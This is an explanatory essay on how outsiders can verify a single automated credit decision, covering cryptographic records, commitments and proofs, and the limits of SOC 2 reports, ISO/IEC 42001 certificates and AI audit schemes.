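# Checking individual AI decisions from outside, and what audits of organisations can and cannot show

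## An automated decision, its records and the people who may want to check it

Banks, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to decide individual cases, such as whether to grant a loan or pay a claim. Outsiders who want to check that such a system works properly mostly get evidence about the organisation that runs it, such as an accountant's opinion on its procedures. Per-decision evidence, which concerns one identified output, is harder to get. It would show which model produced the output, from what inputs and under what rules. Engineers and cryptographers have developed several ways to provide it, and the law gives some people a right to ask for part of it.

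Suppose a lender's AI system makes 1,000,000 credit decisions a year, about 2,700 a day. On 12 March the lender refuses an applicant who has always paid her debts on time. She suspects a mistake. The lender may have used an unapproved model or scored her on somebody else's data. She complains, and the lender sends her a clean report from its auditor.

The report doesn't answer her question. It gives an independent accountant's opinion on the lender's controls (its procedures for preventing or catching errors) over a period such as a year. One control might require a manager to approve every change of model. Even if managers did approve every change, a server that missed an update could still have run last year's model on the afternoon of 12 March. The auditor, who very probably never saw her application, could have signed the same report. Publishing the lender's rules wouldn't answer her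 question either. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that people can still wonder "whether the disclosed rule was actually used" in their own case.

### From application to letter

The lender is the provider here because it runs the AI system and issues the decisions. The steps between the application and the refusal letter are roughly as follows.

| Step | What happens | Record it normally leaves | Who controls the record |
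|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The applicant fills in a form; the lender fetches her file from a credit bureau | The form, the bureau's reply, the time of each | The lender; the bureau and the applicant may keep copies |
| Assembly | Software turns the data into features (numbers such as income or missed payments) or, for a language model, into a prompt | The features or prompt, if the lender stores them | The lender |
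| Loading the model | A server loads one version of the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output | A version label in a deployment log | The lender, or a vendor that hosts the model |
| Inference | The model runs once on her input and returns an estimated chance of default | The score, the time, the settings, any errors | The lender or the vendor |
| Policy rule | Software compares the score with a threshold, say 8 per cent, and refuses anything above it | The outcome, sometimes the version of the rule | The lender |
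| Human sign-off, if any | An employee confirms or overrides the outcome | A name, a time, perhaps a note | The lender |
| Notice | The lender sends the letter | A copy and a dispatch record | The lender; the applicant has the letter |

The last column shows a difficulty for the applicant, who ends up with only a copy of her form and a letter, while the organisation whose conduct she is questioning holds nearly all the records made in between.

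Some of these records are also less reliable than they look. Her form may be accurate but the features wrong, for example because a program read her monthly income as an annual figure. A lender that keeps the form and the score but not the features can't rule out such an error later. A version label such as "3.2" is only a name for a file, and it stays the same if the file changes. A lender that rents its model from a vendor may not know which model it is getting. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, note that customers who reach a model only through a vendor's interface can't tell which version they are using, and that the vendor may substitute one that is cheaper to run.

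What should the lender record, then? Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, draw on English administrative law, where a court reviewing an official's decision looks mainly at the process that led to it. Their list for the moment of decision includes:

- the model's inputs and outputs
- time stamps and system versions
- any exceptional occurrences
- what the system showed to the people using it
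- what those people then did

They add how the organisation communicated the result. They also insist on records of what actually happens, since daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. This is crucial for the applicant, because a manual stating that the system always loads the approved model is evidence only of what the organisation intended.

A record of one step in an automated decision is poor evidence that the next one happened. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes an experimental format for per-decision records that lists four events separately: the decision, the instruction that follows from it, the execution of that instruction and the observed effect. A log entry showing that the system chose "refuse" doesn't establish that anyone sent a letter, or that the letter gave the reason in the log.

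A decision is harder to check once the system that made it has changed. If the applicant complains in June about a decision made in March, and the lender replaced its model in April, someone has to be able to restore the system as it was in March. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) treats this as the key test for auditors, because most audits take place after a system has changed. It suggests that a buyer ask a vendor to restore the evidence for an output that predates the latest update. A lender that has deleted the March model's weights fails this test, even if its logs are good.

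### Who might check, and why they rarely see everything

A verifier is an outside party who checks a claim about the decision, such as the applicant, an external auditor, a regulator, a court or an expert acting for any of them. The lender's internal auditors are not verifiers, and their work would also carry less weight with the applicant. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders don't regard internal audits as independent and that organisations seldom share the results.

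The loan applicant gets the least information about the decision. Kroll and colleagues set out the usual grounds for refusing her more. The scoring formula is a trade secret. It also relies on proxies, such as features of a credit history, for a risk nobody can measure directly, and people who know the formula can improve their proxies without becoming any safer to lend to. This seems a good argument against publishing the formula, but a much weaker one against telling an applicant which of her own data went into it.

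Other people's privacy is harder to get around. To find out whether the lender treated similar applicants alike, she needs their financial files, which the law may forbid the lender to show her. Individual complaints also aren't enough to check the whole system, because people rarely complain about mistakes in their own favour.

An expert acting for her faces the same objections, and sometimes a supplier's as well. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the third party that owned the system claimed intellectual property in it.

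Auditors get more access, under duties of confidentiality, but they are not guaranteed to see the model itself. The audit methods in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) assume that the auditor is not allowed to see the model or its training data, since companies typically treat both as proprietary.

Regulators and courts can often compel disclosure, so secrecy hinders them less, but they still face problems of security and model size. Every extra copy of the weights could be stolen, and a login to the live system may expose the financial records of a million people. A traditional scoring model may fit in a few megabytes, but a language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and needs specialised processors to run.

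A verifier who has the files may still not understand them. Kroll and colleagues observe that the source code of a machine learning system shows how the system learns, but not the rule it learned from its data. A provider can also overwhelm a verifier with documents. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or information in the wrong form, hides what matters as effectively as too little. So methods that check one claim about one output, without opening the rest of the system, are useful even to a verifier with strong legal powers.

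### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Several of those methods rely on the same few cryptographic tools.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 64 characters. A file containing only the character 0, which might mean no missed payments, has a hash beginning 5feceb66. Changing the character to 1 gives a hash beginning 6b86b273, with no visible relation to the first. Different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but in practice nobody can find a pair. Cryptographers call this collision resistance.

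For the lender, a hash repairs the version label. If the deployment log holds the hash of the weights file, an auditor can compare 64 characters and know whether two copies of a 140-gigabyte model are identical. The comparison is unforgiving, because an extra space in a record changes its hash completely. Abak's format therefore fixes the exact layout of a record, byte by byte, before hashing it. (A Merkle tree, which matters for logs, combines many hashes into one.)

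A **digital signature** ties a record to the holder of a key. The lender signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Suppose the lender signs the record "application 4417, 12 March, score 9.1 per cent, refused". If an employee later changes 9.1 to 7.1, the check fails. The usual security requirement, as Balan and colleagues put it, is that an attacker who has seen many signed messages still can't produce a valid signature on a new one.

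The applicant needs independent assurance that the public key belongs to the lender. Even then, a valid signature proves only who signed the record and that it hasn't changed since. Whoever holds the key can sign a false record, as Abak stresses, and the signature will still be valid.

The mathematics behind signatures can also prove weak. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics. But a credit record may be needed as evidence in court years from now, and anyone able to forge signatures by then could fake old records. A lender that starts signing its records today has good reason to use the post-quantum standards.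 Abak's format currently uses the Ed25519 signature scheme, which is not one of them.

A **commitment** is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed document in safe keeping. It must be *hiding*, meaning the published value reveals nothing about the secret, and *binding*, meaning the lender can't later claim to have committed to a different secret.

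A plain hash binds but may not hide. If the lender publishes 5feceb66… as the fingerprint of the applicant's missed payments, anybody can hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matches. The remedy is to mix in a long random number. Write *m* for the secret, *r* for the random number and H for the hash function; the commitment is then

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*),

where ‖ means joining the two end to end. The lender publishes *c* and keeps *r* and *m*. To open the commitment it reveals both, and the verifier recomputes the hash.

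Guessing *m* no longer helps an outsider who doesn't know *r*. The lender could open *c* as 1 after committing to 0 only by finding a collision, here a second random number that produces the same hash. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) derives binding from collision resistance in this way. Hiding takes a further assumption, roughly that the hash function's output looks random.

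The secret can also be a whole model. Luck and colleagues ask how an insurer's customer can know that the company still uses the model that passed its audit, which is almost the applicant's question. Their answer starts with a commitment to the audited weights. Our lender could publish one on 1 January, somewhere that establishes the date (Kroll and colleagues suggest a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal). In June a regulator could demand the weights and the random number from the lender and confirm that the file is the one it committed to in January.

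That would show that the lender had the approved model and kept it, but not that it ran the model on her data on 12 March. The lender could also have committed to gibberish, or could refuse to open the commitment. Outsiders would then know that it had misbehaved but not how, though a court might assume that the missing evidence would have counted against the lender, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

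Applicants can use these tools too. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) extends a protocol of Kroll's so that the authority and the affected person both sign, and the person makes her own commitment to the data she submits. If a lender later claims to have received different figures, her signed commitment is evidence of what she sent. The public never sees the figures. The commitment also protects the lender if the applicant misremembers her income.

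### Two meanings of "attestation"

Accountants and chip designers both talk about attestation, and they mean unrelated things by it.

The accountants' sense is the older one. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a certified public accountant reports on subject matter that another party is responsible for. The subject can be a system or process, such as internal control, at one moment or over a period. It can also be a historical event, so in principle an accountant might report on a single decision, although the lender's report has a different subject.

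*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes attestation in computing, in which a device produces evidence about its own state, typically signed measurements of the software it has loaded. A component called the "Verifier" appraises this evidence, and another system, perhaps a bank's server, uses the result to decide whether to deal with the device. The Verifier is a technical role that a program can fill, and is unrelated to an applicant or a court checking a decision.

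The two documents also differ on who does the attesting. In the accounting standard it is the accountant, who must be independent and must not take over the role of the responsible party. In the computing document it is the device under examination, and trust in what it reports depends on a protected component inside it. A vendor who advertises an "attested" AI system could mean either, so it helps to ask whether an accounting firm or a processor signed the attestation. The accountant's document is an attestation report and the processor's is a hardware attestation, which is easily confused with the first if the word "hardware" is dropped.

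## The separate claims in saying that a decision was properly made

A lender that calls a refusal "properly made" is making several claims at once, and evidence for one of them may not help with the others. A valid signature on the applicant's record, for example, doesn't show that the income in it is hers. There are seven claims to keep apart:

1. The record is unaltered. What the verifier sees is identical, byte for byte, to the record that existed at the time written in it.
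2. The record is complete. No conflicting record of the same decision exists, and no entry is missing.
3. The inputs were true. The data that went into the model correctly described the applicant and her finances on that date.
4. The lender used the approved model. The weights that ran on her application belonged to the version approved for such decisions on that date.
5. The output follows from the model and the inputs. The weights that ran, approved or not, do give the recorded score for the data that went in.
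6. The lender followed its stated rules. These cover the steps around the model, such as the threshold and any review by an employee.
7. The decision was right and fair. The facts justified refusing her, under rules that are themselves lawful and fair.

The applicant, who suspected an unapproved model or somebody else's data, was asking about claims 4 and 3.

### How each claim can fail while the others hold

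Someone can falsify the record of a faultless decision afterwards. Suppose an employee hears of the complaint and expands the note on the file to make an adequate review look more thorough than it was. Only claim 1 is then false. Such changes are easy to make. Kroll and colleagues point out that a log is a file like any other, so someone with access can rewrite it to describe events that never happened. Intruders often do this to hide a break-in.

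For claim 2, suppose the lender uses a language model that picks its words partly at random, so the same application can get different scores. A server times out, and the software scores her twice, giving 7.6 and 9.1 per cent, on either side of the 8 per cent threshold. Under the lender's rules, the later score counts. If the lender shows an auditor only the 9.1, the record is true but incomplete. An operator could also use an incomplete record to cheat, by re-running a randomised program until it gives the preferred result and showing only that run. Kroll and colleagues note that a computer can try thousands of outcomes in minutes.

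Claim 3 fails if the credit bureau confuses her with someone of the same name and sends that person's income, even if the lender did everything right. The lender could use hashes to show that the model received exactly what the bureau sent, but not that the bureau's data was correct. Evidence about inputs therefore often supports only part of this claim.

If a server missed an update but ran the old weights correctly on her true data, only claim 4 is false. Claim 4 can also be false because the model is too new. Many American jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before polling places use it. According to Kroll and colleagues, polling places have in many cases run newer, uncertified versions because of pressure to add features or fix bugs.

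Claim 5 is false if the approved model runs on her true data but the software then stores the wrong result. For example, a server that scores applications in batches of 50 might return the scores in a different order from the applications, so that another applicant's score of 9.1 per cent is recorded as hers.

Suppose the model correctly gives her 7.1 per cent and a clerk refuses her anyway, without the second signature that the lender's rules require. Claim 6 fails, and a proof of the computation would show only that the model did not cause the failure. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or what they assume about it.

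Claim 7 can fail when all the others hold. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, imagines a credit model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes, which correlates with income. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and he thinks reviewers should reject such a model. A lender that approved it could apply it without error to accurate data and still refuse the applicant because of her clothes.

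The reverse can also happen. The old model might have refused her too, in which case the lender broke its procedure but still reached the right answer. But evidence for claim 7 often depends on claim 4. An audit that finds a model free of bias helps the applicant only if that model decided her case.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) draws similar distinctions in a design for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant proposals. The design has a separate check for each of three threats: somebody alters the scores afterwards, the agency runs the wrong model or scoring rubric, or somebody filters a proposal before the model reads it. To guard against filtering, the agency hashes both the original file and the cleaned-up text that goes into the model, so that an auditor can compare the original with what the applicant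 submitted and then examine the conversion. A human panel makes the funding decision and records it separately, so evidence about the scores doesn't show how the panel used them.

### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues combine several of these claims in a property they call procedural regularity, which means that a decision-maker announces a set of rules and applies it consistently in each case. They take the idea from American constitutional law, under which due process requires general rules and not rules made for one person. For software they ask that:

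- every decision uses the same policy
- the decision-maker fixes the policy, and reliably records it, before knowing whom it will affect
- the policy and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision
- no interested party controls any random inputs

Setting the policy early makes it harder to write a rule that targets one person. Such a rule needn't name the person, since a postcode, gender and birth month are often enough to identify someone.

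For the lender, procedural regularity amounts to claims 4 and 5 and the automated part of claim 6. Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary to show procedural regularity.

Publishing a system's code isn't enough to show that a decision was properly made, partly because experts miss faults in code they can read. Heartbleed, a flaw that put most internet users at risk, got through open-source review and went unnoticed for two years. A program's behaviour also depends on its environment. The same line of code can behave differently with another version of the software it relies on, and a program that uses the time of day to generate random numbers gives different results at different times. Some systems update themselves after every decision, so their published rules are out of date as soon as they appear.

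Testing doesn't fill the gap, because nobody can try every possible input. Rice's theorem also shows that, for any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. These limits are a bigger problem for a regulator who wants to know how the system would treat everybody than for the applicant, who is asking about one run on one input that has already happened.

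Publication isn't necessary either, because a verifier can check a decision without seeing the code. Kroll and colleagues propose a scheme based on commitments. In what follows, *P* is the policy (here the model weights and the threshold), *x* is the applicant's data and *y* is the outcome.

1. On 1 January the lender publishes *A*, a dated commitment to *P*.
2. On 12 March it computes *y* = *P*(*x*) and gives the applicant *B*, a commitment to *x*, and *C*, a commitment to *y*.
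3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is that the policy in *A*, applied to the data in *B*, gives the outcome in *C*.
4. If she sues, a court can make the lender open all three commitments and check the contents.

The January commitment alone showed only that the lender had a certain model. The proof also shows the applicant that this model gives her outcome for the data in *B*. The lender could have run a different model on the day and made the proof later, but only if the committed model gives the same outcome, so the switch would not have changed her result. If a million applicants receive proofs that refer to the same *A*, the same model gives all their outcomes. Balan and colleagues describe this use of commitments and proofs for AI models.

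*Accountable Algorithms* uses the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which grants 50,000 visas a year, as its worked example. Some would-be immigrants suspect that the government rigs the lottery, and programming errors led to incorrect results in 2012. Nobody can replay the draw, because the software takes fresh random numbers from the computer each time. Kroll and colleagues propose computing all the random numbers from one recorded starting value, called a seed, which could come partly from a public ceremony and partly from the applicants. The State Department could then prove that the program it had committed to, given the applications and the seed, picks the announced winners.

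The department could still add invented applications to the draw and give any visas they won to people of its choice. Kroll and colleagues accept that proving no extra entries took part is technically difficult, and they point to research on secure voting for methods. So the proof supports claim 5 for every entry in the lottery but doesn't settle claim 2. The scheme also has to be part of the system from the start. A lender that published nothing in January can't use it in June to show that its policy was older than her application.

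### Is regularity worth having without fairness?

A lender can apply a bad rule consistently. Binns (2017) argues in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that accountable decision-makers must give people a justification for what their automated systems produce, and he draws on democratic theory for the principles that justification should appeal to. A lender that proves it followed its policy doesn't seem to have given a justification of that kind.

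Kroll and colleagues concede that procedural regularity doesn't make a policy good, but they argue that it has to come first, because examining an algorithm's properties is fruitless if nobody can tell whether that algorithm made the decision. They add that the same proofs can establish some kinds of fairness, for instance by showing that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender were reversed.

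That example is weaker than it sounds. A model that never sees gender passes the test automatically, but it may still use how long people stay in a job, which is shorter on average for women because some leave to have children. Kroll and colleagues discuss such stand-ins, and they don't claim to settle what counts as discrimination. They want questions of fairness to stay open to review after the decision. This seems right, especially as bias often comes from the society that produced the data and not from a fault in the code, but someone still has to measure how the decisions affect different groups.

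Fixing a policy in advance may also make a bad one harder to change. Legislators often leave laws vague on purpose and let courts work out the details case by case. A program needs an exact rule, so a programmer may have to answer questions that the legislators left open, and those answers then apply to everyone for as long as the software runs. Kroll and colleagues raise this problem and suggest expiry dates, regular reviews and software designed for revision, though they admit that expiry dates may not lead to much rethinking. Their scheme does allow new policies, as long as the lender publishes a new commitment before using one.

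A commitment can even help someone challenge a bad policy, because it preserves the policy as evidence. If the lender's January policy was openly discriminatory, the lender can't swap in a neutral one before the trial. This helps when a judge can open the commitment, but it does little for an applicant who never gets to court.

### Verifying, explaining, reproducing, tracing and auditing

Verifying a decision here means checking one of the seven claims against evidence. People often use words for this that mean something else.

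An explanation gives reasons for a decision. The lender might tell the applicant that her income was too low for the loan. That sounds sensible, and it would accurately describe what the model did even if the income was her namesake's. Kroll warns that explanations risk being "just-so" stories that make a wrong idea more believable. He would rather have organisations disclose the assumptions and choices behind a system and test whether it is fit for its purpose. He may undervalue explanations in a case like this one, since the applicant would at least know to check her income. But verifying a decision is still different from explaining it, because she could have a mathematical proof that 9.1 per cent is the correct output and not know why it wasn't 7.

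Reproducing a decision means running the model again on the recorded inputs and comparing the results. This is relevant to claim 5. It works only if the record includes everything that affected the original run, which for some programs includes the time of day. The new run also repeats any error in the inputs.

Tracing means following the links between records, say from the refusal to the model version and on to the manager who approved it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) sets a broader requirement, which includes how people created the system and for what purpose. However, the lender wrote most of these records, so a verifier who doesn't trust the lender gains little from the links. The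 links also don't establish whether a decision was justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) cites a definition under which each part of a software product should establish its reason for existing, and observes that the traced record contains no assessment of whether it does.

Verma and colleagues define an audit as a systematic and independent evaluation against standards set in advance. A system is auditable if it can undergo such an evaluation, and it can be auditable without being transparent or explainable. Auditability is a property of the system, not a finding about any decision, so the lender's system could be fully auditable even if no auditor ever looked at application 4417.

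### Three questions to ask of every method

Methods for checking a single decision are easier to compare with the same three questions in hand:

1. What must the verifier see?
2. What must the verifier trust?
3. Which of the seven claims does the method establish?

The verifier might need to see the model weights, other people's data or only a short proof, and the lender's objections about secrecy and privacy depend on which. The verifier may also have to trust people and companies, such as the lender's staff or the maker of a processor, as well as the mathematics behind a signature. Every method requires some trust, so it makes sense to ask whether the verifier has better grounds for that trust than for taking the lender's word.

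If the lender emails the applicant an unsigned log entry, she can see the entry but has to trust the lender for everything else. If she doesn't trust the lender, the entry establishes none of the seven claims.

Under the scheme of Kroll and colleagues, she sees three commitments and a proof, but no weights and nobody else's data. She has to trust the cryptography, the publication date of *A*, and whoever, perhaps a regulator, opened *A* and confirmed that it contains the approved policy. Claim 5 then holds for the committed model. Claim 4 also holds for her purposes, because her outcome is the one the approved model gives. If the lender opens *B* to her, she can check part of claim 3 herself, because she knows her own income, though she may not know what the credit bureau's file on her should contain.

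## What an auditor's report on controls states

The lender in the example answered a complaint with a clean report from its auditor. Companies usually keep such reports confidential, but ANS Group, a British company that manages cloud systems for other businesses, has one on its website. Its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) is 145 pages long and covers 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025. ANS doesn't decide on loans, and the report isn't about AI, but a company that hosts AI models for lenders could get a report in the same format.

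SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). SOC 2 reports cover matters such as the security of a supplier's systems. A business can't easily inspect every supplier it relies on, and a supplier with hundreds of customers doesn't want hundreds of inspections. So the supplier hires one accounting firm to examine its controls and shows the result to all its customers. ANS hired A-LIGN Assurance, which signed the report in Tampa, Florida.

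Suppose that on the afternoon of 12 March 2025 an ANS engineer changed a firewall setting that affected one customer. The customer wants to use a report like this to find out whether a manager had approved the change.

### Management's assertion and the auditor's opinion

The report opens with a statement by management, not by the auditor. On 13 October 2025 ANS's general manager for security asserted, to the best of the company's "knowledge and belief", that its description of the system was accurate and its controls were sound. A-LIGN's opinion has the same date and almost the same wording. It has three limbs:

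- **Description.** The report describes the system that ANS designed and put in place during the year.
- **Design.** The controls were suitable for giving reasonable assurance that ANS would keep its commitments to customers, if people carried them out.
- **Operation.** The controls worked effectively throughout the year.

One part of the auditor's opinion covers a document, the description. A-LIGN notes that ANS wrote the description for a broad range of readers and that it may omit things an individual customer cares about, so it could be fair without mentioning the firewall.

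A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the error when people follow it. Requiring a manager's approval before each change is a good design for stopping unapproved changes, even if every manager ignores the requirement. A control operates effectively if people with the right authority carry it out consistently over the period. Only the auditor's conclusion about operating effectiveness depends on what anyone did on a particular day, such as 12 March, and that conclusion covers the whole year.

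The same distinction separates the two types of SOC 2 report. A Type 1 report covers the description and the design on a single date. A Type 2 report, like this one, also covers operation over a period and lists the auditor's tests. If a model vendor offers the lender a Type 1 report dated 1 March, the lender learns which procedures the vendor had on that day, but not whether anyone followed them eleven days later.

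### The criteria and the degree of assurance

In a SOC 2 audit, the auditor measures controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Management chooses which categories the audit covers, and ANS chose only security. ANS also specified the controls that A-LIGN tested under each criterion.

The loan applicant should check whether the report covers processing integrity, which is whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. A lender could get a clean report on security alone even if its software regularly attached scores to the wrong applications. Even if the report covered processing integrity, the auditor would have examined the controls over scoring, not her score.

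Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty. For ANS Group's report, A-LIGN planned its work to get reasonable assurance that ANS's controls gave reasonable assurance that ANS kept its commitments. A-LIGN may therefore be wrong about the controls, and even effective controls may let an error through.

The opinion also holds only "in all material respects". Under the AICPA's standards, an error is material, roughly, if it would probably influence the judgement of the report's intended readers. One unapproved firewall change in a year is unlikely to be material, although it may be the only change that matters to the affected customer. A-LIGN could have found it, listed it and still given a clean opinion.

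A SOC 2 report always comes from an examination, the most demanding of three kinds of engagement in the AICPA's attestation standards.

| Engagement | What the accountant does | What the accountant reports |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Gathers enough evidence for reasonable assurance, for instance by inspecting records | An opinion |
| Review | Mostly asks questions and analyses data, for limited assurance | Whether anything came to light that calls for a material correction |
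| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out specific steps that the client has agreed to | What each step found, with no opinion |

The AICPA doesn't allow reviews of internal control, so a vendor that advertises an AICPA "review" of its controls is using the word loosely. Outside the United States, accountants often work under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. It distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance much as the AICPA's standards do.

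Agreed-upon procedures would suit the firewall question best. ANS could ask an accountant to find the record of the change, compare the time of the approval with the time of the change, and report both. The lender could commission similar work on application 4417. So accountants can examine single events, but examining every disputed decision would be expensive, and clients mostly pay them to examine controls.

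### Suppliers, customers and intended readers

ANS runs the system on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which A-LIGN left out of its examination. Accountants call this a carve-out. The report lists controls Azure ought to have, such as guards at its data centres and quarterly reviews of who may enter them. It doesn't disclose Azure's actual controls, and A-LIGN didn't evaluate them.

ANS monitors Azure partly by reading attestation reports about it. A-LIGN tested whether ANS reviews such reports and questionnaires from its suppliers, but the evidence it lists for that test is the questionnaires for a sample of suppliers. An ANS customer who worries about Azure therefore depends on ANS having read someone else's report carefully. A carve-out could matter even more to the loan applicant, because if an outside vendor hosts the model, the lender's auditor may not have examined anything that determines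 which weights ran.

ANS Group's report also lists seven things that customers should do, such as supervising how their own staff use the service and telling ANS who may approve certain configuration changes. The opinion on operation depends on customers having done these things. If the customer never updated its list of approvers, and ANS made the 12 March change because one of the customer's former employees asked for it, A-LIGN's opinion would still be correct despite the bad outcome.

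In a paragraph on inherent limitations, A-LIGN also warns that human error, or people getting around the rules, can defeat any system of controls. It adds that applying its conclusions to the future is risky, because conditions change and compliance may deteriorate. The report was already more than ten weeks out of date when A-LIGN signed it. These warnings are standard wording, but they mean that a failure on 12 March would not by itself contradict the opinion.

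A-LIGN restricts use of the report to a list of readers that includes ANS, its customers and prospective customers, and certain business partners and regulators, provided they understand such things as internal control and its limits. The public is not on the list, although anyone can now download the report from ANS's website, where it is still marked "Commercial in Confidence". If the lender's report has the same restriction, the applicant is not one of its intended readers. SOC 3, the AICPA's version for general readers, includes the auditor's opinion but leaves out the detailed tests and results, though she would probably learn more from the tests than from the opinion.

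### One control that passed and one that failed

Those tests take up more than 120 pages in Section 4 of ANS Group's report. Each row gives a control, the test A-LIGN performed and the result.

One control requires management to authorise and approve system changes before anyone implements them. To test it, A-LIGN inspected the change tickets (the records in which staff request and approve a change) for a sample of changes to infrastructure, operating systems, databases and applications. The result was "No exceptions noted."

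This is the closest the report comes to the event of 12 March. Each ticket concerns one change, so if the firewall ticket was in the sample, A-LIGN examined the record the customer wants. But the row doesn't identify the tickets, or give the size of the sample or the number of changes ANS made that year. The customer therefore can't tell whether A-LIGN looked at this ticket, or calculate how much a clean sample proves about the other changes. The engineer might also have changed the setting without a ticket, in which case A-LIGN could have discovered the change only by starting from the firewall's own records.

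A perfect ticket shows that a manager approved a change, but it doesn't show that the engineer made that change. The lender's server that missed an update is an example of this kind of failure.

A-LIGN names four methods of testing: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting records and repeating a control itself. The choice of method makes a big difference. Another control requires ANS staff to acknowledge the employee handbook and code of conduct every year. A-LIGN asked the head of compliance about this requirement and read the handbook, and noted no exceptions from either test. It then looked for signed acknowledgements from 25 current employees and found that none had made one.

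The first two tests established that the rule existed, but only the signatures could show whether people followed it. ANS's management replied that it asks for the acknowledgement during an annual staff review and that sickness and maternity leave often cause gaps. Such absences hardly explain gaps in all 25 cases, and A-LIGN did not test the reply.

A-LIGN still gave a clean opinion, which isn't necessarily a mistake. The handbook control is one of several that support a general criterion about integrity and ethical values, and A-LIGN found no exceptions when it tested, for instance, background checks and the acknowledgements that new employees sign. But someone who read only the opinion wouldn't know that one control had failed every time the auditor looked for evidence of it. An applicant or regulator who obtains a lender's report should therefore read the rows on model changes first.

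### Certificates of a management system

Some AI companies show customers a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 instead of, or as well as, an attestation report. This international standard, published in 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which it governs its use of AI. The standard requires the organisation to assess risks, consider effects on people, check its own performance and keep improving. A certification body audits the organisation and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, typically for three years with a shorter audit each year.

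The certificate is usually a page or two long. It names the organisation, the standard and the activities covered, but has no list of tests and exceptions like the one in Section 4. An attestation report covers a finished period, whereas a certificate remains valid into the future unless the certification body withdraws it. Companies blur the two when they advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", because a SOC 2 examination produces an opinion, not a certificate. Even ANS Group's report mixes the terms, listing an "attestation ISO report" among the documents that A-LIGN inspected.

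An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines the organisation. The auditor may look at records of individual AI systems to see whether the organisation's routines work, but the certificate does not establish that any model is accurate. The certificate might still help the loan applicant indirectly. The standard's list of controls includes keeping event logs while an AI system is in use, so a certified lender is more likely to have a record of her case.

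### What schemes written for AI examine

The security criteria in ANS Group's report date from 2017 and cover all kinds of computer systems, so an auditor can apply them without testing how a model behaves. Newer schemes deal more specifically with AI, but none is designed to check an individual output that somebody received. They differ in how much they examine the model as well as the organisation.

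In October 2026 the AICPA partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has its own certification for AI agents, AIUC-1. The partners call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai (2026) explains in *Schellman CEO* that it combines a SOC 2 examination with technical testing of the agents, including new tests every quarter. She considers this promising, but she runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance.

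The SOC 2 half covers the organisation, and the AIUC-1 half covers the AI system. Testers see the system's outputs, but only for their own test cases. For systems that change often, quarterly retesting is better than annual testing. If a vendor released a faulty version in February, a test in April might expose it, while an annual test might not take place until December. But the April test wouldn't show which version had handled a customer's case on 12 March.

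Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of the companies that build the most capable models, which they define as those no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would get access to confidential information and use it to verify a company's claims about safety and security. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

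- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. At the lower levels auditors rely more on what the company gives them, and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4 auditors could rule out any material deception by the company.

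As the levels rise, the audit expands from the model to the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want this because they think risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, and that testing a model in isolation can mislead. That seems right for the dangers they have in mind, such as the theft of a model or its use in cyberattacks. A high level brings the auditor no closer to a single disputed output, though it would give the person disputing it better grounds for believing the company's records.

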